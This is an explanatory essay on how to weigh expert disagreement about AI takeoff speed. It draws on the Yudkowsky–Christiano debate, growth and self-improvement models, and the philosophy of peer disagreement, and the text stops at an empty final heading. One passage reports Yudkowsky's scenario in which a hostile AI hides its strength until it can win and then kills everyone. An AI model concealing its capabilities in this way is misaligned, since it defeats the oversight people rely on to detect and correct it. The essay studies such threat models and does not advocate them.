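# How to respond when expert forecasters disagree about AI takeoff

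## The takeoff dispute and the problem of peer disagreement

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being roughly as useful as a human to being far more useful. Forecasters have disagreed since 2008 about how abrupt it will be. Some expect AI to transform the economy over several years before it far outstrips people. Others expect a jump, preceded by little that most people would recognise as a warning.

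Extensive argument has not ended the disagreement. On 14 September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, debated takeoff by message for about two hours. Yudkowsky had spent the previous few hours going through Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) passage by passage. They resumed the discussion on 20 and 21 September. Scott Alexander retells the exchange for outsiders in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). He calls both men very smart and reports that they agreed they would not settle the question that day.

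Each man then knew that a capable person had considered much the same material and reached a different forecast, a fact he could not have learned from the arguments themselves. Philosophers study how to respond to such information under the heading of peer disagreement. Onlookers, who may have no forecast of their own, also have to decide what to make of two able people who contradict each other.

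### What the parties mean by takeoff

AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff as AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, and says the criteria for when it has happened are generally ambiguous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, with slow ones taking decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth instead. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Alexander estimates that world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. In a slow takeoff, therefore, the world economy would spend some years growing at more than six times its present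 rate before growing faster still.

The two schemes can classify the same takeoff differently. A six-year takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition and could be slow by Christiano's. The most useful definitions for the dispute keep Christiano's idea but drop his exact numbers. A fast takeoff is so abrupt that no long period of large but lesser economic impact comes before it. A gradual takeoff follows years of steadily growing impact. Many writers call a gradual takeoff a "slow takeoff", which can mislead newcomers because it may begin sooner than a fast one.

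Much of the dispute concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to include cases in which the process merely speeds progress up by some multiple and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. In this sense, a person can expect recursive self-improvement without expecting a fast takeoff, as Christiano does. He thinks AI will speed up AI research slightly, then significantly, then radically.

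### Credence, odds and likelihood ratio

Few people in the dispute claim certainty. Christiano has been the best-known defender of the gradual view since 2018, yet he told Alexander that his credence in a fast takeoff (his degree of confidence that it would happen, stated as a probability) was about one third.

For working out the effect of new evidence, odds are more convenient. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a credence of one third gives odds of 0.5. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule for updating is then a multiplication:

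new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To convert odds back into a credence, we divide the odds by one plus the odds. If a forecaster starts with odds of 1 on a fast takeoff, and then observes something three times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it is not, her new odds are 1 × 3 = 3. Her credence rises from 0.5 to 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75.

The same rule explains how two people can agree about a piece of evidence and still hold very different credences. Suppose one forecaster starts with a credence of 1/3 and another with 0.9, so their odds are 0.5 and 9. Both make the observation just described and give it a likelihood ratio of 3. Their odds become 1.5 and 27, and their credences 0.6 and about 0.96. Both forecasters' odds have tripled, so the second's are still eighteen times the first's. A disagreement that persists after new evidence therefore doesn't prove that either forecaster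 misread the evidence.

### The debates since 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began the dispute in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson expected gradual change, like that of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, while Yudkowsky expected much faster change. They debated in person in June 2011, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the exchange as a book in 2013.

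Christiano's essay, published on 24 February 2018, revived some of Hanson's arguments, added others, and made Christiano the main spokesman for the gradual side. Hanson had expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains, which Alexander thought looked less and less likely as machine learning advanced. Christiano and Yudkowsky's conversations followed in September 2021.

Since 2025 the argument has centred on the automation of AI research. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path from coding assistants to systems that do research by themselves. They disagreed about what would come afterwards and how quickly, and the academics doubted explosive growth more often than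 staff at the leading companies did. The interviewers had invited 182 people and did not sample at random, so the interviews are good evidence that informed researchers are split but do not reliably show how many are on each side.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, describes a third position besides gradual and rapid takeoff, which is that fundamental constraints will limit the pace of improvement whatever part AI plays in research. In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automated research could compress years of advances into months or less. Their co-authors include the chief scientist of OpenAI, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they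 name several frictions that could slow the process, including diminishing returns.

Part of the process has begun since 2008. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in March 2026 AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work by itself, with people supervising only at a high level, and that the share had risen to 26% by August. Anthropic made these measurements of itself, and they don't settle the old question, because Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky could all have accepted that AI would one day do such work. They disagreed about what would happen before then and how fast things would move afterward.

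### Epistemic peers and the two main answers

How you should respond to a disagreement depends in part on who disagrees with you. Croce's encyclopedia entry *The Epistemology of Disagreement* gives the example of a layperson who disagrees with a virologist about the safety of a vaccine. It is generally rational for the layperson to adopt the virologist's view. The hard case is disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone who, judged before the disagreement came to light, is as likely as you to be right on the question. Croce's example is a couple who disagree about whether they spent last year's holiday in Italy or Portugal. Both were there, both have ordinary memories, and neither had a reason to think the other less reliable before the subject came up.

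Two people can be peers even if they have different strengths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) says that one may have better evidence and the other more time or fewer biases, and they are still peers if these advantages cancel out. A forecaster who knows more economic history and one who knows more about machine learning could therefore be peers about takeoff. This is much harder to judge than in the holiday example, because the couple have years of checked memories to go by, while nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeoffs.

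Philosophers give two main answers to the question of what peers should do:

- Conciliationism is the view that learning of a peer's disagreement should move you substantially towards the peer.
- The steadfast view is that you may sometimes keep your credence unchanged after learning that a peer disagrees.

A forecaster with a credence of one third in a fast takeoff might discover that a peer has a credence of 0.9. She would raise her credence well above one third if she were a conciliationist, but on the steadfast view she could leave it unchanged if her grounds were good enough. Croce also describes intermediate positions, on which the right response depends on the strength of a person's original reasons.

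### Why the speed matters for preparation

Alexander explains why the answer matters. In a gradual takeoff, people will notice that a transformation is under way before the situation becomes catastrophic. They will have time to test how AI systems slightly below human level respond and to win the support of governments and others, so they will not have to get everything right in advance. But nobody will be in charge, and the outcome will depend on ordinary political and economic competition among many actors.

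In a fast takeoff there is little warning, and conventional opinion may still place transformative AI thirty years away when it arrives. Researchers must therefore work out beforehand how to make such a system safe, with no chance to learn by trial and error. Whoever builds the first system controls the process. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff you expect, the less you should focus on getting every technical detail right ahead of time, and the more you should focus on building the capacity to steer government and corporate policy.

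The contrast needs two qualifications. A commenter whom Alexander quotes found the gradual world potentially more frightening, because powerful but lesser systems might already have changed the world so much that a plan made today would no longer fit. Steady progress also warns only the people who can see it. The review of AGI forecasting notes that rapid acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories before the systems had much economic effect. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. For this reason, Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on the automation of AI research. They add that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, so a government that waits for the warning may act too late.

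Preparing for takeoff also requires a choice, even from someone who suspends judgement about the forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor whose colleagues disagree about whether a patient needs surgery or medication. She can suspend judgement about which treatment is better, but she still has to decide what to do, and if she spends days investigating, she has in effect decided against surgery for those days. Likewise, a laboratory that waits for the takeoff dispute to end has chosen the preparations its current budget already funds.

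How much the dispute matters to a given choice depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Imagine a funder choosing between technical work that helps only in a fast takeoff and policy work that helps only in a gradual one. If each would do equal good in its own case, she should fund the technical work when she thinks a fast takeoff is the more likely of the two. A forecaster who gives a fast takeoff a one in three chance would then advise her to fund the policy work, while one who gives it nine in ten would advise the technical work. If the technical work would do three times as much good, the threshold falls to one in four, and both forecasters would recommend it. Real projects are rarely so specialised. Alexander advises preparing for both kinds of takeoff and worrying about their relative likelihood only in the few cases where there is a real trade-off.

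### The questions in order

Someone who disagrees with an able forecaster about takeoff has several questions to answer. Their order matters because answering an early one can make a later one unnecessary.

1. Do the two of you disagree about the same thing? If one means Bostrom's minutes to days and the other means Christiano's test of world output, you may give different numbers and expect the same future.
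2. Is the other forecaster your peer on this question? If one of you is plainly better placed, the case is closer to that of the layperson and the virologist.
3. Should a peer's disagreement lower your confidence at all? Conciliationists and defenders of the steadfast view part ways here.
4. If you should move, how far? You also have to choose whether to report the credence that you reached from the arguments alone or the one that you hold after giving weight to what others believe.
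5. Has one side failed to understand the other's argument? Yudkowsky and Christiano both raised this suspicion in 2021, and if it is correct it bears on the second question as well.
6. What can further discussion achieve, and what should you conclude if the disagreement outlasts it?
7. Which observations would the two views lead you to expect in different degrees? You and the other forecaster need to agree on what each result would mean before either of you has seen it.

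## Checking that the forecasters disagree about the same question

A dispute is verbal if it disappears once both sides stop using the disputed word and describe what they expect in other terms. The question "Will takeoff be fast?" can easily lead to a verbal dispute, because "fast" may refer to how quickly the world economy grows, how many months pass between two levels of AI, or how large the biggest single advance is. Separating these questions resolves part of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky, but much of it remains.

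### What the world-output test measures

Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year, which anyone can check against published statistics. In his 2021 commentary on *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky objected that this test misses what he expects. In his main scenario, output grows at about 5% a year until an extremely capable AI kills everyone, so the statistics never record a year of 30% growth, let alone 3,000%. He was willing to count an AI's conversion of the solar system over a few days as the first one-year doubling, and on that reading he was confident that no four-year doubling would come before it.

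The test therefore does separate the two men, but Yudkowsky's answer rests partly on beliefs about things other than AI. He argues that world output is the sum of so many activities, with so many bottlenecks, that a large advance in one hardly changes the total. Regulators can also keep a working technology out of use. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car, because the car needs government approval. A hostile AI would also have a reason to hide its strength until it could win, and growth would look unremarkable in the meantime. Someone who accepted all this could believe that AI will improve as gradually as Christiano thinks and still give Yudkowsky's answer about output.

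Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought Yudkowsky would put the chance of the gradual outcome far below 30%, because many conditions all have to hold. AI able to double world output must arrive before the world ends, and it must not lead to superintelligence within four years. Companies must choose to apply it across the whole economy, and governments must let them.

A takeoff can fail the test even if nobody obstructs or conceals anything. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. If the AI part starts small and grows quickly, it hardly affects total output until it is about to dominate. A comment below the post, evidently by Christiano, works through the simplest case, in which AI can replace people perfectly and total output is human output plus AI output.

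Suppose human output is 100 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output reaches 100, and the total goes from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI output was a little over 1, so the total had risen from about 101 to 200. Ordinary growth in human output is enough to make that a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as gradual. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 50, and the total rose from about 100 to 150 over the previous four years. Ordinary growth in human output is too slow to make that a full doubling, so this takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grew smoothly in both cases.

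In the same comment, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by his own test, from the 30% he gave when he proposed the test to 40–50%. Almost all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary, like the two above. But his probability of a sudden leap of the sort Yudkowsky's side describes had kept falling and was below 10%, though he said the figure depended on the exact definition.

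He also thought that a takeoff might be fast by one measure of output and slow by another, depending on how one values AI research relative to other mental work. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at the research group Forethought, shows how much this choice can matter in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He gives a probability of about 25% that AI will take less than a year to go from being able to do 20% of the mental work in the world economy to being able to do all of it. If we count only the work of AI research, his probability falls to about 10%. The difference arises because he expects AI to automate its own field first, so AI research will already be moving faster by the time AI can do 20% of the world's mental work.

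### Why "slow" misleads

The label "slow" is misleading because Christiano expects AI to have more impact sooner. He thinks AI will transform the economy before anyone builds a system far beyond human ability, so at any given point before then, the world will have more AI in it and will have changed more than in a fast takeoff. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* also criticizes the label and adds that a smooth takeoff might well be faster in calendar time.

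Yudkowsky disputed the claim that a slow takeoff means more impact sooner. That claim holds only if the slow-takeoff and fast-takeoff forecasts give the same date for superintelligence, and they usually don't. For example, one forecaster might expect AI to transform the economy from 2030 and reach superintelligence in 2038, while another expects little change until superintelligence arrives in 2034. The first predicts more impact in 2032, but the second predicts earlier superintelligence. Each can fairly claim to expect faster progress, so the forecasters need to say which event they are dating.

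A smooth takeoff can also be short. Suppose that the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ calculations to train and the first superintelligence takes 10³⁴. If developers' computing power grows slightly more than threefold each year, the second arrives about a year after the first. No breakthrough occurs, but there is no long period of lesser impact. A forecaster who expects this agrees with Christiano about how AI improves and with Yudkowsky about how much warning people will get.

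### The argument from worse versions

Once the words are out of the way, there is still an argument to disagree about. Christiano's reasoning has roughly four steps:

1. For most technologies, it is easier to build a slightly worse version than the thing itself.
2. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world.
3. Many people are trying to build useful AI, and they will invest heavily as its value becomes clear.
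4. Somebody will therefore build and use the worse version first, and the world will change a great deal before the extremely powerful AI exists.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, and expects AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander illustrates this with a programming assistant that might do 1% of the work of creating a new AI. Later systems might do 5% or 50%, and an AI that could do everything a person does would do 100%. If the automated part takes no time, research goes 1.01 times as fast at 1%, twice as fast at 50%, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Christiano expects research to spend a noticeable period at twice its original speed, and another at ten times, before it reaches a hundred times.

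Defenders of the gradual view also argue that the pace of AI progress would not jump when AI overtakes human researchers as its main source. Suppose that researchers working alone would double AI's ability every year. When AI's contribution equals theirs, the two together would double AI's ability in six months. If AI could have driven progress far faster than people could, it would have overtaken them earlier.

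Yudkowsky agrees that every invention has precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even a tenth of the effect. He notes that a nuclear pile almost able to sustain a chain reaction existed an hour before one that could. But no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. A self-driving car that can handle 99% of situations on the road is worth almost nothing, because the remaining 1% keeps it off the road. Similarly, an AI that was nearly capable of doing research by itself might contribute very little until the last missing part was in place. The handover argument would then fail, because the AI's contribution would go from almost nothing to more than the human one.

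The historical record gives some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in technology and found ten events that produced large, well-documented jumps. It looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so we can't apply the rate of ten in 38 to AI. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate a rate that we could apply and got 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the right starting figure for AI might be as low as 5%. Many of the jumps were in qualities of secondary importance. For example, the German "Paris Gun" of the First World War fired shells six times as high as anything before it but had little military value. Other jumps occurred when a technology first became usable, as when the first aeroplane able to cross the Atlantic without stopping did so faster than any ship. Christiano can point to the first group, because people put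 more effort into what matters most and leave fewer gaps there. The second group fits Yudkowsky's argument better, because an aeroplane that could fly only 95% of the way across would not have provided 95% of the benefit.

Even a single case can look gradual or sudden depending on the units. Christiano first estimated, using handicap stones, that the programs that mastered the board game Go were about five years ahead of the earlier trend. Yudkowsky suspected that someone might have picked those units afterwards because they made the jump look small, and he asked for Elo ratings, which are based on game results. The 2017 program AlphaZero was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012, while earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so Go programs had made about sixteen years of progress in five. Christiano adjusted for extra hardware and inflated ratings, settled on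 about ten years ahead of schedule, and agreed that ten was a lot more than five. He still thought Go was a poor guide to AI in general, because few people had been working on it before.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The strongest historical example for a jump comes from biology. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but have had little effect on the planet. Alexander points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to what the animals could do, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. The second was also quick by evolution's standards, since animals have been evolving for about 500 million years and our common ancestor with chimpanzees lived only about seven million years ago. The same fraction of the history of AI, which began in the mid-1950s, is about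 one year.

Christiano admits that the case is awkward for him, but replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for science or technology. Abilities that would have made them good engineers brought them little advantage, so simple changes that would have produced those abilities could go unmade for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has never set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales leap, but only because the management had ignored something obvious. AI developers do care about usefulness, so on this argument they will make such changes as soon as they find them, and a lot of unused ability will not build up.

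Yudkowsky answers that Christiano has explained why AI might go differently but hasn't given a reason to think it will. Human brains evolved for chipping stone and outwitting rivals, yet they can design nuclear plants, and evolution got there from an ape by changing comparatively few genes. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a design can yield a mind that copes with a vastly wider range of problems, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. Developers searching for useful systems may therefore hit on such a change as abruptly as evolution did.

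Alexander thought that Christiano won this exchange, in the sense that the analogy should carry little weight. I think the analogy does establish Yudkowsky's claim that such a change is possible. But one case of evolution is very little evidence of how likely developers are to encounter the change late and all at once, after building many weaker systems that people already rely on.

### Two models of self-improvement

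Arithmetic helps to show what each side's picture of recursive self-improvement implies. In the first model, each doubling of an AI's ability takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next take 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and the whole series adds up to a finite time:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

The AI is twice as able after 12 months, four times after 18, eight times after 21 and sixteen times after 22.5. Physical limits would stop the process before month 24, when the formula gives an infinite value. The rule never changes, yet every doubling after the first falls in the second year. If we run the rule backwards, the previous doubling took 24 months and the one before that took 48. So if world output followed this rule, it would pass Christiano's test, with a four-year doubling well before a one-year doubling.

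The second model is the nuclear pile. When a neutron splits an atom, it releases further neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number in the next generation for each one in the present generation. Yudkowsky brought it up in answer to Christiano's claim about mediocre self-improvement. With a factor of 0.999, a single neutron gives rise to a chain that dies out, and the total over all generations, the first neutron included, is

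1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 1,000

With a factor of 1.001, the total grows without limit, so a change of about 0.2% in the factor turns a reaction that dies out into one that doesn't stop.

The chain reaction analogy leaves out time. After 100 generations, the weaker reaction has 0.90 neutrons for each one it started with and the stronger has 1.11, so an observer could easily confuse them. After 10,000 generations, the weaker has almost none and the stronger has about 22,000. Those 10,000 generations take less than two minutes if each lasts a hundredth of a second, but 192 years if each lasts a week.

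The two models address different questions. The series of doublings shows how long each stage lasts under a given rule, while the chain reaction shows that a small improvement in a design can have an enormous effect on where the process ends. Both could be true of AI. To get a fast takeoff from the chain reaction, Yudkowsky must also assume that the generations are short or that the factor goes far past 1 in a single step. Christiano must also assume that people use the AI involved in the early, long doublings, because otherwise the world will see nothing of them.

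### Estimating the feedback loop in software

Since 2025, researchers have tried to replace such toy models with estimates. Much of this work covers only software, assuming that the stock of chips stays fixed and that AI improves only because AI systems doing research find better methods. Each improvement lets the same chips run more of these systems, which then find further improvements. But ideas also get harder to find, which counteracts this feedback.

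A single number, usually written *r*, expresses the balance between the two. Davidson and his co-authors use it for the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and *r* is 1. Each doubling of efficiency then needs twice as much research as the last, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so every doubling takes equally long. For any value of *r*, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and the doublings take longer and longer if it is below 1.

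*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates. Eth and Davidson's estimate ranges from 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden's has a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The lowest central value, 0.83, comes from computer chess. The table applies the formula to several of these values, assuming that the first doubling takes 12 months and that researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work.

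| Value of *r* | Where it comes from | Second doubling takes | All doublings together take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | computer chess | 13.8 months | no finite time |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli's baseline | 11.5 months | about 23 years |
| 1.2 | computer vision | 10.7 months | about 9 years |
| 1.89 | language models | 8.7 months | about 3.6 years |
| 4 | top of Eth and Davidson's range | 7.1 months | about 2.5 years |
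| no limit | ideas never get harder to find | 6 months | 2 years |

The series that adds up to 24 months is the extreme case, in which ideas never get harder to find. At lower values of *r*, an "intelligence explosion", in the technical sense of progress that keeps accelerating by itself, could take decades. The total time is also proportional to the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, an *r* of 1.2 would give about nine months instead of nine years. Two forecasters can therefore agree that *r* is above 1 and still disagree widely about how abrupt takeoff will be.

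Tadepalli argues that one number isn't enough. If all research effort were interchangeable, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research a unit of computing power yields on tasks that AI can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power is spread thinly over more tasks. A lasting acceleration requires returns above 1 for both.

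To estimate the return for efficiency, Tadepalli divides one growth rate by another. The work that a given amount of computing can do has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the number of researchers at the leading companies by a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the logarithms, 0.92 by 0.86, gives a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The horizon is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software. Based on his estimate of how research work is spread over short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability.

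Both figures are above 1 but very uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, so a forecaster shouldn't adopt it as her own probability. The draws are more useful for finding the source of the uncertainty. When they are sorted by the speed of efficiency progress, an explosion never occurred in the slowest fifth and occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth. Two people who disagree about this model should therefore compare their estimates of efficiency progress first.

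### Whether computing power would stop the loop

The main objection to these models is that AI researchers must test their ideas by training systems, which takes computing power, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one input can stand in for another. At zero, adding researchers without adding computing power produces no more research, just as adding bicycle frames without adding wheels produces no more bicycles. At 1, if both inputs are equally important, a hundred times as much research labour gives ten times the output with the same computing power. Above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of chips.

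Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for leading AI companies and got two opposite answers. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so the loop could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Their other model accounts for the increasing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest systems, and there the estimate fell to about zero. Their data were limited, especially on wages and on the computing power used for research, so the results don't establish which model is right. But they do show that the disagreement is about whether progress depends on full-scale experiments. Someone who thinks small experiments are informative enough can answer the bottleneck objection by saying that better software lets the same chips run more of them, but this reply has little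 force against someone who thinks large experiments are indispensable.

Tadepalli's model doesn't settle the matter, because he counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers and leaves out what they need for experiments and training. His estimate of 1.07 for the return to research effort may even be too high. He attributes all of the progress in efficiency to growth in staff, and if extra chips for experiments produced part of it, the return to research effort alone is lower. We can use his results to answer a simpler version of the objection, that any research task AI cannot do will hold back all the others. He assumes that tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If we set it to zero, so that no task can make up for another, the return on capability falls from 3.45 to about 1.35, still above 1. Tasks that only people can do at first need not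 stop the acceleration if AI takes them over quickly enough.

### Which premise each side rejects

Christiano rejects the premise that AI systems will be nearly worthless until they gain one missing component, and overwhelming once they have it. He expects AI to become general while it is still weak, because generality is valuable and developers will accept slower, more expensive systems to get it. He accepts that nuclear weapons were an exception to his pattern. He has written that he would be fairly persuaded of a jump in AI if the arguments for it were nearly as strong as those for a jump in explosive power.

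Yudkowsky rejects the premise that an almost complete system has almost as much effect as a complete one, and he doubts that "before" means years before. He is also less confident that investors and companies will find every profitable improvement promptly. *Foom and doom 1: Brain in a box in a basement*, a later defence of the fast view, takes up this last point. It concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with enormous profits at stake, but it lists things that could have been invented years earlier, such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. These examples show that markets overlook things, but they are less persuasive about AI, where far more people are searching and far more money depends on the result.

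The recent models of software progress do little to settle this dispute. Tadepalli assumes that capability and efficiency respond to progress in the same proportion at every level, so progress in his model can accelerate without limit but cannot include the kind of sudden discovery Yudkowsky has in mind. An estimate of *r* from recent years measures the returns to today's methods, so Yudkowsky can accept a low value and still expect a jump from a different method. Christiano can accept a high value, since he has always expected runaway growth eventually. The model does not include world output, so an estimate of *r* cannot settle how Christiano's test will come out.

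Others in the debate reject different premises. Those who raise the computing power objection deny that the supply of researchers is what limits progress. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is already making AI research much easier but denies that a fast takeoff follows. Someone who holds either view may doubt a fast takeoff as much as Christiano does, or more, yet disagree with him about whether runaway growth is coming at all.

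### Writing the question down

Before going further with a disagreement about takeoff, the two forecasters should put it in writing.

1. Write one proposition that does not contain the words "fast", "slow" or "takeoff". Christiano's test will do: world output will double over a complete four-year period before the start of any one-year period in which it doubles.
2. Give it a date, such as the end of 2045, and agree what to say if neither kind of doubling has happened by then. Agree also how to count a catastrophe that leaves nobody to collect the statistics.
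3. Name one measure, such as the World Bank's figures for world output after inflation. If one of you cares more about the pace of AI research than about output, write a second proposition for that and keep the answers apart.
4. Each of you then writes down a credence for every possible outcome.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 40% chance to a four-year doubling first, 20% to a one-year doubling or a catastrophe first, and 40% to neither by 2045. The other gives 5%, 75% and 20%. If asked how likely a fast takeoff is, they would say 20% and 75%. But the first forecaster thinks it quite likely that no takeoff will happen by 2045. Among the cases where one does, the first forecaster's credence in a fast takeoff is 20/60, or one third, and the second's is 75/80, or about 94%. Part of the original difference was about whether a takeoff would happen by 2045, and they can discuss that separately.

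The labels "gradual" and "fast" make Christiano and Yudkowsky seem further apart on the output test than they were. Christiano told Alexander that the probability of a fast takeoff was about one third, and Bensinger's remark implies that Yudkowsky would have put it well above 70%. Christiano's later revision narrowed the gap further. They still disagreed widely about the likelihood of a sudden leap.

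## Judging whether the other forecaster is a peer

The more reliable Christiano or Yudkowsky considers the other, the more their remaining disagreement should trouble him. Philosophers define an epistemic peer in two main ways, and what a forecaster needs to find out about an opponent depends on the definition.

### Two definitions

Thomas Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) counts two people as peers on a question if they know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equals in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) instead treats someone as your peer about a claim if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it.

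Two forecasters can be peers by Kelly's definition but not by Elga's. Suppose they have read the same papers and are equally able in general, but one of them answers in ten minutes at the end of a long day. She is more likely to be wrong on this occasion. Forecasters with different strengths can also be peers by Elga's definition but not by Kelly's, if those strengths leave them equally likely to be right.

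It also matters that Elga asks about cases of disagreement, not about accuracy in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who is very confident that global warming is happening. He thinks his acquaintance Taylor knows the expert consensus as well as he does and is equally likely to judge the matter correctly. But he also thinks that if Taylor denied it, there would be a 95% chance that he was right and she was wrong. He expects her to agree, so he would take a denial as a sign that she had made a mistake.

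Janice and Danny are students who get similar grades in mathematics. When their homework answers have differed, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%. If they disagree about the next problem, Danny has no reason to favour his own answer unless something sets this problem apart, such as his having had much more time to work on it.

Confidence about global warming has support that anyone can check, including measurements and a scientific consensus. Nobody has that kind of support for a forecast about takeoff. If a forecaster is 95% sure that takeoff will be gradual and, because of that confidence, dismisses every opponent as she would dismiss Taylor, she is relying on the reasoning that they dispute.

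### What a disagreement implies about who is right

Suppose that two forecasters each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the chance of the reverse is also 0.16. When they disagree, each therefore has a 50% chance of being right.

If one forecaster is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, the chance that only the better one is right is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the chance that only the other is right is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. When they disagree, the better one is right with probability 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. The table adds two cases in which the gap is only four percentage points.

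| A is right | B is right | Only A is right | Only B is right | Chance that A is right, given that they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 0.27 | 0.07 | 79% |
| 99% | 95% | 0.0495 | 0.0095 | 84% |
| 60% | 56% | 0.264 | 0.224 | 54% |

A gap of four points matters a lot between two very reliable people, because one makes five times as many mistakes as the other, but it hardly matters between two people who are only slightly better than chance. Takeoff forecasters are probably much closer to the last row than to the third, so a forecaster with slightly more knowledge or skill than the other has little reason to expect to be the one who is right.

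Forecasters who read the same books and talk to the same colleagues are unlikely to make independent errors. If they are equally accurate, this doesn't change which of them is more likely to be right when they disagree, because shared errors reduce each one's chance of being right alone by the same amount. But when one is more accurate, shared errors make that forecaster more likely to be right in a disagreement. Suppose two forecasters who are right 90% and 70% of the time are both right in 68% of cases, instead of the 63% that independence implies. Then only the better one is right in 22% of cases and only the other in 2%, so the better one is right in about 92% of their disagreements.

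### The independence principle

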